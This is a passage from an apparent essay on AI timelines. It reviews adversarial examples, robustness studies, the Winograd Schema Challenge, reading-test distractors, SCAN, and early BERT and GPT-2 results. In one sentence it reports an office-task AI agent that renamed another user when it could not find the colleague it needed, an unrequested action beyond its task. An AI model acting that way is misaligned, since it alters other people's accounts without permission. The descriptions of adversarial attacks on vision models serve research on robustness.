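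Researchers call this shortcut learning. A model learns a rule that works on its training data and on test data from the same source, but fails when conditions change. The problem doesn't show up in test scores because the shortcut works on the test data too. Reading comprehension tests had the same problem, which researchers exposed by adding misleading sentences to the passages.

### Did networks grasp objects?

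Many people concluded that image classifiers had learned surface statistics rather than what the objects were. Goodfellow's team thought the classifiers had not learned the concepts that determine the right label, and compared them to a Potemkin village, a front that convinces only until someone looks behind it. If so, progress on ImageNet was weak evidence of progress towards general intelligence. Learning those concepts might require a new kind of learning, and nobody knew how long that would take to find.

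Goodfellow and colleagues were less pessimistic than this use of their work suggests. They considered it somewhat misguided to single out deep networks because these, unlike simple linear models, can in principle represent a function that resists such attacks. Ordinary training does not require them to learn one.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues gave a more fundamental reply in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). They defined a feature as any function *f* that turns an image *x* into a number. With two categories labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a feature is useful if the average of *y* × *f*(*x*) is above zero, meaning that it tends to point to the right category. It is robust if the average stays above zero even after an attacker makes the worst permitted change to each image. A feature can be useful without being robust, and nothing in ordinary training discourages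 a model from using such features.

To test whether real photographs contain them, the team invisibly altered every photograph in the CIFAR-10 training set until an ordinary network put it in a randomly chosen wrong category, then labelled it with that category. A photograph of a dog, for example, might be labelled "cat". To a person, the results look like ordinary photographs with meaningless labels. The team then trained a new network only on these photographs and tested it on normal ones with correct labels. It got 63.3% right, compared with the 10% expected from guessing.

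A harder version of the experiment gave each category a fixed wrong label, so that every dog, for example, was labelled a cat. A network that learned from the visible content would consistently give wrong answers and fail the normal test. The new network still scored 43.7%, so the invisible patterns must carry real information that a network can use to recognise cats it has never seen. This also explains why attacks transfer between networks, since networks trained on similar photographs find similar patterns.

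Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged that some adversarial examples arise in other ways. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these adversarial bugs and attributes them to blind spots in one network's weights. The useful patterns may also be less alien than they first seemed. A single network's alteration looks like noise, but *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) reports that averaging the alterations from many networks brings out shapes people recognise, such as parts of a frog.

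This reply weakens the claim that classifiers had learned nothing real. They had solved the problem their developers set, which was to predict labels using any evidence that worked. The reply doesn't show that classifiers are safe to rely on, because a pattern that predicts the label in one set of photographs may be missing from another, or someone may remove it.

### Do adversarial examples work on people?

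If adversarial examples also fooled people, vulnerability to them could hardly be an obstacle to intelligence. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues showed 38 people pictures for 63 or 71 milliseconds and asked, for example, whether each one contained a cat or a dog. They had altered some pictures to mislead all ten networks in a group, each fitted with an added layer imitating the blurring in the human eye. People made more mistakes on these pictures than on pictures with the same pattern added upside down, so poorer image quality alone didn't explain the mistakes. When neither answer was right, people chose the one the attack was aiming for more often than chance.

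The changes were visible and four times as large as those in the CIFAR-10 tests, but people generally still gave the right answer when they had no time limit. The study showed that human vision is sensitive to some of the same patterns as the networks, but people were far harder to mislead.

Later experiments support both halves of that conclusion. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023), Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues gave people unlimited time to compare two versions of the same photograph and asked which looked more like a given thing, such as a cat. People chose the version altered towards "cat" slightly more often than chance, even when no pixel value had changed by more than 2 out of 255. The alterations shifted people's choices by a few percentage points, whereas a similar change can reverse a network's answer.

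Psychologists also disagreed about whether people can understand image classifiers' mistakes. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019) reports that people can often predict the label a classifier will give. A reply, *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020), reports that agreement between people and classifiers fell to near chance once the experimenters controlled which images and answers people saw.

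### Robustness since 2019

Adversarial training improved slowly. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reported 73.7% accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images and 93.7% on unaltered ones, with the same limit on pixel changes, 8 out of 255, that Mądry's team had used. Accuracy on attacked images had risen about 28 percentage points in seven years, although the later tests used stronger attacks. The best network trained on 500 million images, nearly all generated by other AI models, while CIFAR-10 supplies only 50,000 for training.

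Bartoldson and colleagues also trained many networks of different sizes on different amounts of data and fitted curves to the results. The curves level off near 90% accuracy, however much compute is available. To find out why, three members of the team classified the 2,629 altered images that had defeated their best network. Average human accuracy came to 90.5%, assuming that people would get all the other images right. Some of the images no longer looked like their label, and a few clearly showed a different animal. A perfect score on this test is therefore probably impossible, and a network at 90% would be about as accurate as a person.

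That human figure comes from three raters, all of whom worked on the project. Matching it on this task, classifying tiny photographs into ten categories, is estimated to take about 10^30 operations with 2024 methods, hundreds of millions of times the compute that the team's best network used. A better method could reduce this greatly, but larger networks alone would not close the gap with any realistic amount of compute.

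Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper pessimistic about the whole field, describe even robustness to small perturbations as "largely unsolved to this day". *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) treats vulnerability to such perturbations as typical of a whole class of networks. Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, attacked two newer models that answer questions about pictures, LLaVA and Llama 3.2 Vision, and reduced the accuracy of both. Llama 3.2 Vision was less accurate than LLaVA on unaltered pictures, but its accuracy fell less under attack.

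Robustness to image changes not designed as attacks followed a different course, with the gap between networks and people narrowing as networks and training sets grew. Veerabadran and colleagues cite work in which machines overtook people on some kinds of image noise, though the machines still made different mistakes. Reliance on texture also declined. In 2023 Google researchers reported that ViT-22B, a vision network with 22 billion weights trained on about four billion images, matched the shape in 87% of its answers on the test with mixed shapes and textures. That is close to the human figure, and it was achieved without repainting the training pictures.

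### What a persistent flaw says about dates

A forecaster in 2018 who thought AGI would have to resist adversarial examples had good reason to expect it late. Defences were failing almost as fast as researchers published them, and robustness has since improved slowly enough to justify that pessimism. The argument was weak in assuming that models had to become robust before they could become capable. Models learned to write software and solve competition mathematics while researchers were still struggling to protect a classifier of small photographs.

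Between 2013 and 2017, errors on ordinary ImageNet photographs kept falling sharply, although nobody had fixed the vulnerability to adversarial examples that Szegedy's team found. Much less capable linear classifiers had the same weakness. Vulnerability to attack was evidently a poor measure of how much useful work a system could do, so its persistence was weak evidence about when machines would do most kinds of work. Texture bias was an even weaker reason to expect AGI late, since the paper that made it famous also showed how to remove most of it.

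As with the Go programs, these failures were better evidence about reliability than about capability. People fall for tricks too, but a trick that works on one copy of a model works on every copy, and often on other models as well. This matters for work such as screening for fraud or handling strangers' messages.

Language models make the problem harder to measure. An attacker can write any text, and Rando and colleagues point out that nobody has a formal definition of the harmful answers a defence should prevent. In 2018 it was reasonable to predict that AI would remain insecure for a long time, but that prediction supported a low near-term probability of AGI only for forecasters who required AGI to work reliably under attack.

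## Common sense in language: the Winograd Schema Challenge and reading tests

Walsh named common-sense reasoning among the fundamental difficulties for AI. It relies on everyday knowledge that people seldom state, such as the fact that a large object won't fit into a small box. Researchers usually tested it with short questions about language that almost any adult could answer. The best-known test was the Winograd Schema Challenge. Its only contest was held in 2016, and every program that entered failed. By the end of 2019, the best systems were answering about 90% of the challenge's questions correctly.

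### The councilmen and the demonstrators

The test takes its name from Terry Winograd, who used this example in his 1972 doctoral thesis: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Readers take "they" to mean the councilmen, but if "feared" is changed to "advocated", they take it to mean the demonstrators. The two versions have the same grammar, so grammar can't explain the change. People presumably use what they know about permits and protests, for example that officials have a reason to refuse a permit if they fear violence or if the demonstrators call for it.

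Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern made such pairs, called Winograd schemas, into a test in *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (2012). They offered it as an alternative to the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation and can do well with jokes and evasions. Their test uses one sentence from each pair, chosen at random. A program that always picks the noun nearest the pronoun will be right about one sentence in each pair and wrong about the other, so it will average 50%.

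The designers also tried to exclude questions that a program could answer from word associations. For example, they rejected a pair about women who stopped taking pills because they were "pregnant" or "carcinogenic", since pills can't be pregnant. They thought it "wildly implausible" that word statistics could reverse the answer in the councilmen example. A program would need background knowledge, which they expected would most likely be written in a formal language, with procedures for reasoning about it. They would accept statistical methods if those worked better, but they felt that using statistics without any knowledge of the world would go against the spirit of the test.

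### From guessing to 90%

The contest took place in New York in July 2016, with a prize of $25,000. Schemas are hard to write (Davis managed about three an hour), so the first round used 60 ordinary pronoun questions, mostly from published books. As Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz report in *The First Winograd Schema Challenge at IJCAI-16*, programs had to get at least 90% right to win. Six programs from four teams entered. The best scored 48%, or 58% after the organisers corrected a punctuation problem in the input files. Random guessing would have scored 44%. No program reached the second round, which would have used real schemas.

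*Human tests of materials for the Winograd Schema Challenge 2016* (Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz, 2016) reports that people found the candidate questions easy, with 91% of the answers from 21 people matching the intended ones. Charlie Ortiz told IEEE Spectrum that he didn't expect anyone to pass the next contest, which was planned for 2018 but never took place. He also said that a winning program would have demonstrated a significant amount of common-sense knowledge.

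That year GLUE, a widely used set of language tests, included the schemas in a different form. A program read the sentence about the councilmen and had to decide whether "The demonstrators feared violence" followed from it. Systems based on Google's language model BERT did no better than always giving the most common answer, according to *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022), a retrospective by people who had helped to create the challenge. BERT had improved results on most of the other GLUE tests, so at the end of 2018 common sense looked like an exception to its success.

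Models did poorly on GLUE's version of the Winograd schemas partly because of its format. GLUE supplied only 634 training examples for this task, and models did much better when researchers turned the questions back into a choice between two nouns. In May 2019 a BERT system that used this approach and had extra training on other pronoun questions scored 74.7% on the GLUE version. Another system reached 89% the next month.

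In June 2018, Trinh and Le's *A Simple Method for Commonsense Reasoning* described a different method, which needed no training questions. It replaced the pronoun with each candidate in turn and used a language model to calculate which sentence was more probable. For "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", the program compares "the trophy is too big" with "the suitcase is too big". The table gives the scores that Kocijan and colleagues compiled for the standard collection of 273 schema sentences. Random guessing would score 50%.

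| System | Extra training on pronoun questions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules and web searches, 2018 | None | 57.1% |
| Trinh and Le's language models, June 2018 | None | 63.7% |
| BERT, 2019 | None | 60.3% |
| GPT-2, February 2019 | None | 70.7% |
| BERT, May 2019 | Yes | 72.5% |
| RoBERTa, November 2019 | Yes, from a much larger collection | 90.1% |
| GPT-3, 2020 | None | 88.3% |
| People, on 143 of the schemas | | 92.1% |

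Two changes produced the jump between May and November 2019. The first was RoBERTa, a version of BERT that Facebook had trained for longer on about ten times as much text. The second was that researchers at the Allen Institute for AI trained RoBERTa further on WinoGrande, a new collection of about 44,000 similar questions written by paid online workers. The older collection that many teams used had 1,322 training questions.

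GPT-3 nearly matched RoBERTa without the practice questions. It used the same basic approach as GPT-2, with a network more than a hundred times as large. OpenAI found many of the schemas in GPT-3's training text, but the model scored only slightly lower on questions without that overlap.

### What the defeat showed

Kocijan and colleagues accept that machines have beaten the challenge, but deny that it measured common sense. Their team includes Davis and Morgenstern, two of the designers, and Gary Marcus, a psychologist and prominent critic of deep learning. They write that the designers had assumed a machine would have to solve the problem the way people do. They cite evidence that models that chose the right noun often could not pick the correct explanation for the choice. They also cite an experiment in which scores fell considerably after researchers tightened the marking and removed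 other flaws. That experiment covered only models with extra training on pronoun questions, so it doesn't explain GPT-3's result.

Some of the schemas were also easier than their designers had intended. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the owner has to get "it" repaired. A program could choose the roof just because people talk about repairing roofs much more often than repairing trees. In *A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches*, Kocijan, Lukasiewicz and colleagues (2020) count 37 such sentences among the 273. This flaw explains little of the improvement. A program that answered all 37 correctly and guessed the rest would score about 57%. To score 90%, it would have to answer at least 88% of the other 236 correctly.

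In 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis by email that clever engineers would solve this one narrow type of problem without solving language understanding. The organisers' verdict was therefore not entirely an excuse made after programs had succeeded. But the designers and Ortiz had expected success to mean much more. The low scores of 2016 showed that the programs of the time lacked common sense, which few people doubted. If a program can pass the test without common sense, those scores were poor evidence about how long it would take to build programs that have it.

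Researchers had designed WinoGrande to be harder, partly by using RoBERTa to remove questions with statistical giveaways. RoBERTa scored 79.1% on it in 2019, and a specialised system reached about 91% in 2021, against 94% for people. *WinoWhat* (2025) reworded every question in WinoGrande's validation set, which developers use to check models. All the models tested did worse on the reworded questions, in every category of common-sense knowledge, and the paper concluded that memorised questions could not fully explain the drop. Rewording should matter little to a reader who has worked out the situation a question describes, so the original scores probably still exaggerate how well these models work out such situations.

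### A distracting sentence

Reading comprehension tests made the technology look more capable in 2017. The main one, SQuAD, contained 107,785 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, and each answer was a phrase in the paragraph. Its F1 score measures how much the words in a program's answer overlap with those in the correct answer. The best program had reached 84.7%, close to the human score of 91.2%.

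In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) tested whether programs with such scores understood what they read. They ended each paragraph with an added sentence that resembled the question but did not answer it. Given the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?", their software replaced "ABC" with "NBC" and "domestic" with "foreign", supplied the false answer "Central Park", and produced a statement that the NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution. Paid workers corrected the grammar and rejected any sentence that contradicted the true answer.

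In another example, the question is which quarterback was 38 years old in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the answer in the paragraph is John Elway. After the researchers added "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV", a leading program changed its answer to Jeff Dean.

Across 16 published programs, the average score fell from 75.4% to 36.4%. People's scores also fell, from 92.6% to 79.5%, but this attack tried several sentences and counted the one that did the most damage, which gives anyone more chances to make a mistake. Jia and Liang also ran a fairer comparison, in which they added one randomly chosen sentence. People scored 89.2%, about three points below their original score, while the programs averaged 46.6%, nearly 29 points below theirs.

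These programs were insensitive to changes that gave a sentence a different meaning. The image classifiers that Szegedy's team had fooled showed the opposite weakness, changing their answers when the picture looked the same to a person. *Did the Model Understand the Question?* (2018) traces some of the reading programs' errors to words in the question that had little influence on the answer. A program that gives almost no weight to "Super" can't distinguish the Super Bowl from an invented Champ Bowl.

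SQuAD scores had therefore made machines seem closer to human reading than they were, and a forecaster who discounted them in 2017 was right. The result was weaker evidence about later systems, because most of the 16 programs had learned to read almost entirely from SQuAD, where matching words was usually enough.

Irrelevant text still misleads much stronger models. In 2025 researchers from the companies Collinear AI and ServiceNow, among others, added irrelevant remarks to mathematics problems. One remark, that cats sleep most of their lives, more than doubled the chance that a model would answer wrongly. But models such as DeepSeek's R1 rarely made mistakes on the original problems, so they still answered the great majority correctly, whereas the programs of 2017 had lost about half their score.

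### Learning to jump twice

A person who learns a new verb, "to dax", immediately understands "dax twice" and "sing and dax". Linguists and philosophers call this ability to combine known parts compositionality, and some had argued since the 1980s that neural networks could not have it. Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, tested for it in networks that read a sentence one word at a time, the leading type in machine translation at the time.

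Lake and Baroni's test, SCAN, has 20,910 commands built from 13 words. The network must translate each command into a sequence of actions. "Jump left" becomes a left turn followed by a jump, and "jump around right" becomes a right turn and a jump, repeated four times. They tried 180 network designs, trained each one five times, and varied which commands they left out of training.

| Commands in the test | Best average accuracy |
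|---|---|
| A random fifth of all commands | 99.8% |
| Commands that need more actions than any in training | 20.8% |
| Combinations with "turn left", which training showed only alone | 90.3% |
| Combinations with "jump", which training showed only alone | 1.2% |

The networks could handle new combinations when training had covered similar ones. In the random test, one network reached about 93% accuracy after seeing only 4% of the commands. But the networks had not learned a rule such as "*x* twice means do *x*, then do *x* again", which would have worked for any verb. "Turn left" was easier than "jump" because turning left is also part of commands such as "walk left", so training had shown the networks how to combine it with other actions.

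The network turns each command into a list of numbers and treats commands with similar lists alike. Its list for "run" was close to those for "walk" and "look", but its list for "jump" was far from all the others, so nothing it had learned about "run twice" carried over to "jump". When training included eight different combinations with "jump", accuracy on the rest rose to 38%, and with 32 it reached 88%. Lake and Baroni suggested that this inability to extract rules was one reason neural networks needed so much data.

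That would make SCAN important evidence for long timelines, because a learner that needs dozens of examples of every new word will struggle in a job full of unfamiliar situations. But a network trained on only 13 words has little evidence that jumping is the same kind of thing as walking. Lake and Baroni acknowledged this problem, so they tried adding combinations. A network already trained on a great deal of English would have learned that "jump" is a verb.

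Other researchers disagreed about how much SCAN showed. *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018) tested networks on new combinations of words they had already seen in use, and confirmed the failure. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argued that SCAN does not necessarily test strong generalisation. By 2019 a different kind of network had done better, but according to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), its errors followed no pattern, which suggested that it had not fully mastered any of the rules either.

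Pretraining did help greatly. In 2022 Google researchers gave 14 worked examples to a version of GPT-3 trained on computer code and prompted it to break each command into smaller ones. The model solved at least 99% of SCAN, including the commands that need longer sequences. With more ordinary step-by-step prompting it solved only 16%, so the ability depended heavily on the prompt. SCAN had also been on the web for years and may have been in the model's training data.

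SCAN revealed a real weakness in networks that start with no knowledge, but not a permanent limit of deep learning. In 2023 Lake and Baroni trained a network to combine new words about as well as people do, by giving it many small practice tasks in which the meanings of words kept changing. They had suggested this approach as a possible solution in their original paper. In 2025 Florian Redhardt and colleagues reported that ordinary networks could learn to combine parts of tasks simply through more data and larger size, provided that training covered enough of the possible combinations. Networks had failed the "jump" test because their training covered so few.

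### Writing knowledge down or learning it from text

The fullest argument that common sense would take a long time came from Davis and Marcus (2015), in *Commonsense Reasoning and Commonsense Knowledge in Artificial Intelligence*. They held that reading, seeing and handling objects at a human level all require basic knowledge of time, space, physical interactions and other people's minds. A machine would have to represent this knowledge in a form it could reason with. They listed five obstacles:

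- Researchers had hardly begun to analyse many kinds of everyday knowledge, such as how social institutions work.
- Situations that seem simple can have complicated logic. In *The Godfather*, a film producer finds his horse's severed head in his bed. To follow the scene, a viewer must grasp that one man intends another to realise that he could easily have him killed.
- Most common-sense conclusions are plausible rather than certain, and no theory covered all the ways in which people reach them.
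- Most everyday facts come up very rarely. A robot waiter should not serve wine in a glass with a dead cockroach in it, but few texts mention this. A system can therefore improve quickly on common cases and then slow down.
- It is hard to know how general a rule should be. A pin leaves a hole in a carrot, and a nail leaves one in wood, but a pin leaves no lasting hole in water.

No existing method seemed close to overcoming these problems. Staff on the CYC project had been entering facts by hand since 1984, and outsiders still couldn't tell how much common sense the system had. NELL, a program that collected facts from the web, had listed 9,047 amphibians and no poems. Davis and Marcus thought mining text this way was impressive but unlikely to be enough, and they wanted researchers to combine several approaches. They gave no date, but decades was a reasonable estimate if people had to analyse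 each area of everyday knowledge before a machine could use it.

The opposing view was that a machine could acquire this knowledge by learning to predict text. Someone who writes about packing a suitcase relies on facts about size without stating them, and a model that captures those facts will predict the next words better. Trinh and Le concluded in June 2018 that language models trained on massive amounts of text can capture many aspects of the world's knowledge, especially common sense. The same month, in the paper that introduced GPT, Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI suggested that a language model learns to perform many other tasks because doing so improves its predictions. *Is there a 'Simple' Machine Learning Method for Commonsense Reasoning?* replied to Trinh and Le in October 2018 and denied that data-driven methods could be serious models of the reasoning that language requires.

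A less famous result favoured the learning side. In 2019 a researcher wrote a logic program that solved 240 of 285 schema sentences when a person supplied the relevant background knowledge and translated each sentence into logic. The program solved only 120 when software did both jobs, according to Kocijan and colleagues' 2020 review. The main difficulty was evidently in reading the sentence and finding the right facts, rather than in reasoning from them. Pretrained language models soon became much better at the first two tasks.

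Davis and Marcus have not changed their minds. Around the end of 2024, their essay *AI still lacks “common” sense, 70 years later* rejected the idea that common sense simply emerges from large amounts of text. One of their examples was a model's answer that an astronaut on the far side of the Moon could see the Earth. They also cited a test of AI agents on 175 office tasks, in which the best agent completed 24%. One agent could not find the colleague it needed in a chat program, so it renamed another user. Agents have become much more capable since then, but mistakes like these illustrate the long tail of rare cases that worried Davis and Marcus in 2015.

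Both sides were partly right. The schemas were a poor measure of general common sense, since RoBERTa nearly matched people on them but could do little else without further training. But later large language models answer everyday questions on almost any subject, including whether to serve wine with a cockroach in it, without anyone having analysed those subjects one by one. The 2015 argument was stronger on reliability than on how much work it would take to get most everyday cases right.

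In late 2018 there was little evidence that models could learn common sense from text. Trinh and Le's models had answered about 174 of 273 questions correctly, when guessing would have given about 137. The difference was too large to be luck, but the score was still far below the human level. The result justified doubt about the claim that people would have to build common sense by hand. Forecasters who listed common sense as a separate breakthrough, decades away, were usually relying on that claim.

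## BERT and GPT-2 as evidence at the time of their release

Google published BERT in October 2018, and OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. Both models learned from ordinary, unlabelled text. They were the best evidence forecasters had before 2020 on whether larger networks and more text could overcome limits that seemed to require new ideas.

### Filling gaps and predicting the next word

Both models are transformers, a network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017. A transformer represents each word in a passage as a list of numbers, and each layer updates these lists using information from other words.

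In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) describe training a network mainly to fill gaps in text. A program picks 15% of the words in a passage at random and replaces most of them with a blank. In "The surgeon washed her ___ before the operation", the words on both sides suggest "hands". The network gives a probability to every word in its vocabulary, and training raises the probability of the original word. They also trained it to judge whether one passage had followed another in the original document or came from somewhere else.

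GPT-2 predicts the next word using only the words before it. The probability it gives to a whole text is the product of its probabilities for each word in turn:

*p*(text) = *p*(word 1) × *p*(word 2, given word 1) × *p*(word 3, given words 1 and 2) × …

Training adjusts the weights to make this product as large as possible for real text. The penalty for each word is −log *p*, so it is 1.2 for a word the model gave a 30% chance and 4.6 for a word it gave a 1% chance. Researchers usually report the average penalty as perplexity, which is e raised to that average. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words.

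Neither task needs human labels, because the text already contains the answers. People had to label ImageNet's photographs and write SQuAD's questions, but a program can hide a word. BERT trained on about 3.3 billion words from books and Wikipedia. GPT-2 trained on 40 gigabytes of text from eight million web pages, which OpenAI chose because Reddit users had linked to them and other users had approved of the links.

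The two tasks produce different strengths. BERT uses the words on both sides of a gap, which helps it analyse a passage. When Devlin and colleagues trained a similar network to use only earlier words, the score on SQuAD, the reading comprehension test, fell from 87.9 to 77.8. GPT-2 can write by choosing a next word, adding it to the text and repeating.

### BERT's gains

To use BERT for a task, developers add a small output layer and train the whole network on labelled examples. This step, called fine-tuning, took at most an hour on one of Google's AI processors. The table compares BERT's results with the best earlier ones that Devlin and colleagues list.

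| Test | Best earlier system | BERT | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE, a set of language tests | 72.8 | 80.5 | not given |
| SQuAD 1.1 | 91.7 | 93.2 | 91.2 |
| SQuAD 2.0, where some questions have no answer in the passage | 78.0 | 83.1 | 89.5 |
| SWAG, choosing the likeliest continuation of a scene | 78.0 | 86.3 | 85 to 88 |

The score of 93.2 on SQuAD came from an ensemble of seven BERT models with extra training on another set of questions. A single model with that training scored 91.8, still above the human score.

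Earlier systems had often used a network designed for one task, but BERT used nearly the same network for every task. It also improved results where labelled data were scarce. On one GLUE task with 2,500 training examples, it scored 70.1%, compared with 61.7% for the best earlier system. Devlin and colleagues also trained versions with 3 to 24 layers. On a task with about 3,600 examples, accuracy rose from 79.8% for the smallest to 87.8% for the largest. They believed this was the first convincing demonstration that very large models bring large gains on tasks with very little training data.

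That result weakened one common argument for long timelines, that deep learning would need a huge labelled dataset for every new task. But BERT still needed some labelled examples, and it was pretrained on far more words than any child hears.

### GPT-2 without task-specific training

GPT-2 posed a more direct challenge, because OpenAI tested it without fine-tuning. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019), Radford, Wu and colleagues gave the trained model each task as text to continue. To get a summary, they followed a news article with "TL;DR:", an abbreviation that often introduces summaries online. To get a translation, they supplied some English sentences with their French equivalents, then a new English sentence followed by an equals sign.

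As with the first GPT, OpenAI's researchers expected GPT-2 to learn tasks by predicting text, because learning a task helps a model predict text. Web pages contain many accidental demonstrations of tasks, such as an article that quotes a remark in French and then translates it into English.

GPT-2 did best on tests close to its training task. It set records on seven of eight standard tests of word prediction, though it had trained on none of them and rival systems usually had. On the eighth, which shuffles sentences and so destroys their context, it did much worse than the best rival. Radford and colleagues trained four sizes of the model:

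| Weights | Last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | Missing names in children's books | Perplexity on Wikipedia articles (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 117 million | 46.0% | 83.4% | 37.5 |
| 345 million | 55.5% | 87.1% | 26.4 |
| 762 million | 60.1% | 88.0% | 22.1 |
| 1,542 million (GPT-2) | 63.2% | 89.1% | 17.5 |
| Previous record | 59.2% | 82.3% | 18.3 |
| People | over 95% | 92% | unknown |

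Its results on other tasks ranged from respectable to very poor:

- In a test of conversational questions about a passage, GPT-2 scored 55, compared with 89 for people. This matched or beat three of four systems that had trained on more than 127,000 questions. However, it often used simple tricks, such as answering a "who" question with any name from the passage.
- Its summaries scored 21.4 on a measure of word overlap with human summaries. Three sentences picked at random from the article scored 21.0, and the best system scored 32.8. Without the "TL;DR:" hint, GPT-2's score fell to 15.0, so the hint did make it attempt a summary.
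- It scored 11.5 on translation from French to English, compared with 33.5 for the best system trained without paired translations, and only 5 in the other direction. Its training text contained just 10 megabytes of French, because OpenAI had tried to remove pages in other languages.
- It answered 4.1% of a set of factual questions correctly. The smallest model got less than 1%, while systems that could search for documents got 30% to 50%.

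Radford and colleagues called this performance far from usable in practice. They also reported that even the largest model underfit its training text, meaning it had not yet learned all it could from that text. GPT-2 predicted new text about as well as its training text. Larger versions did better on both, and prediction was still improving with longer training. A forecaster could therefore expect a larger model to predict the next word better without any new ideas.

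It was less clear whether better prediction would produce useful abilities. Each doubling in GPT-2's size raised its accuracy on LAMBADA by about six percentage points at first, then four, then three. If each further doubling had added about a quarter less than the one before, accuracy would have levelled off near 72%, far below the human level. Four models were too few to show whether that would happen.

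### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Two 2019 studies showed that BERT's scores could greatly exaggerate what it had learned. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) examined MNLI, the largest GLUE task, in which a program reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The smaller version of BERT got 84% right.

McCoy and colleagues suspected that models used a shortcut, judging that one sentence implies another whenever the first contains all the second's words. A model using this shortcut would correctly judge that "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge", but it would also wrongly judge that the same sentence implies "The actor was paid by the judge". In MNLI's training data, 2,158 examples supported the shortcut and only 261 contradicted it.

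The team generated 30,000 new sentence pairs in three groups, each testing one form of the shortcut. The shortcut gave the right answer for half of the pairs and the wrong answer for the rest. Depending on the group, BERT got 95% to 99% right when the shortcut worked and 4% to 16% when it failed. Guessing would have scored 50%. BERT was wrong on every pair like "The doctors visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctors", where the first sentence does not imply the second. Paid online workers averaged 76%, with nearly equal scores on both halves, and three linguists averaged 97%.

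The weakness came partly from the training data. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 pairs of the same kinds, equal to about 8% of the original training set, BERT got almost every new pair right. It might simply have learned the sentence patterns, so they also tested it on patterns left out of training. BERT learned to avoid the shortcut on some of these but not all, scoring 97% on one pattern and 0% on another.

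*Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019) traced BERT's near-human score on a test of argument comprehension entirely to accidental clues in the wording. Each item in the test gives a claim, a reason for it and two possible unstated assumptions, and the program must choose the assumption that makes the reason support the claim. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right assumption is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do. *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017), which introduced the test, had concluded from early experiments that a program could not solve it by looking at words and phrases alone.

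BERT's best run out of 20 scored 77%, three points below people with no training in the task. Niven and Kao then trained it on the two assumptions alone. Its best run still scored 71%, although the task should have been impossible without the claim and the reason. The assumptions contained verbal clues. For example, "not" appeared in just one of the two assumptions in 64% of the items, and choosing that one gave the right answer in 61% of those items.

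To remove the clues, they added a copy of each item with the claim reversed. When the claim is that Google *is* a harmful monopoly, the other assumption becomes the right one, so every word that appears in the right answer in one version appears in the wrong answer in the other. BERT's best score fell to 53%, and its average was 50%, the same as guessing.

Niven and Kao concluded that BERT had "learned nothing about argument comprehension". Their experiment supports this for a BERT model fine-tuned on 1,210 flawed examples. It doesn't rule out that a larger model, or one fine-tuned on better examples, could learn to follow arguments.

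After these studies, a forecaster should have discounted BERT's test scores heavily, much as Jia and Liang's distracting sentences had justified discounting earlier SQuAD scores. The studies were weaker evidence against pretraining itself, because models without pretraining used the same shortcuts. Two of the three such models that McCoy's team tested got no more than 3% right in any group of pairs where the shortcut failed. GPT-2's results were also less open to this criticism, because it had not trained on the tests' own examples and so could not have learned accidental clues from them.

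### What people wrote at the time

In February 2019 most public discussion of GPT-2 was about its writing. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) included a news story about English-speaking unicorns and other samples that stayed on topic for a page. The company withheld the full model at first because it feared people would use it to produce fake news and spam. It admitted that it had chosen the samples by hand and that the model sometimes described fires burning under water. It also predicted, importantly for timelines, that performance on tasks such as translation would improve further with more compute and data.

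Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist with a widely read blog, made the most ambitious case for GPT-2's importance in Slate Star Codex's *Do Neural Nets Dream Of Electric Hobbits?*. He wrote that "modeling language necessarily involves modeling the world", and drew on a theory in neuroscience that the brain learns about the world by constantly predicting its next sensory input. On this view, GPT-2 worked in the same way as a brain, but far less well. Its *Lord of the Rings* story had suitable characters, a battle and stirring speeches, but was inconsistent about whether there was one ring or two. Alexander compared this to a dream, and suggested that a weak prediction machine might naturally produce dreamlike writing. In a follow-up post that week, he called GPT-2 a step towards general intelligence.

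In *Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences*, the writer Sarah Constantin drew a different lesson from the same samples. They seemed normal when she skimmed them, but not when she concentrated. One unicorn had a single distinctive horn in one sentence and four in the next. She concluded that GPT-2 could pass for a person only with readers who weren't paying attention. She thought machine learning could do effortless pattern recognition but generally not deliberate reasoning.

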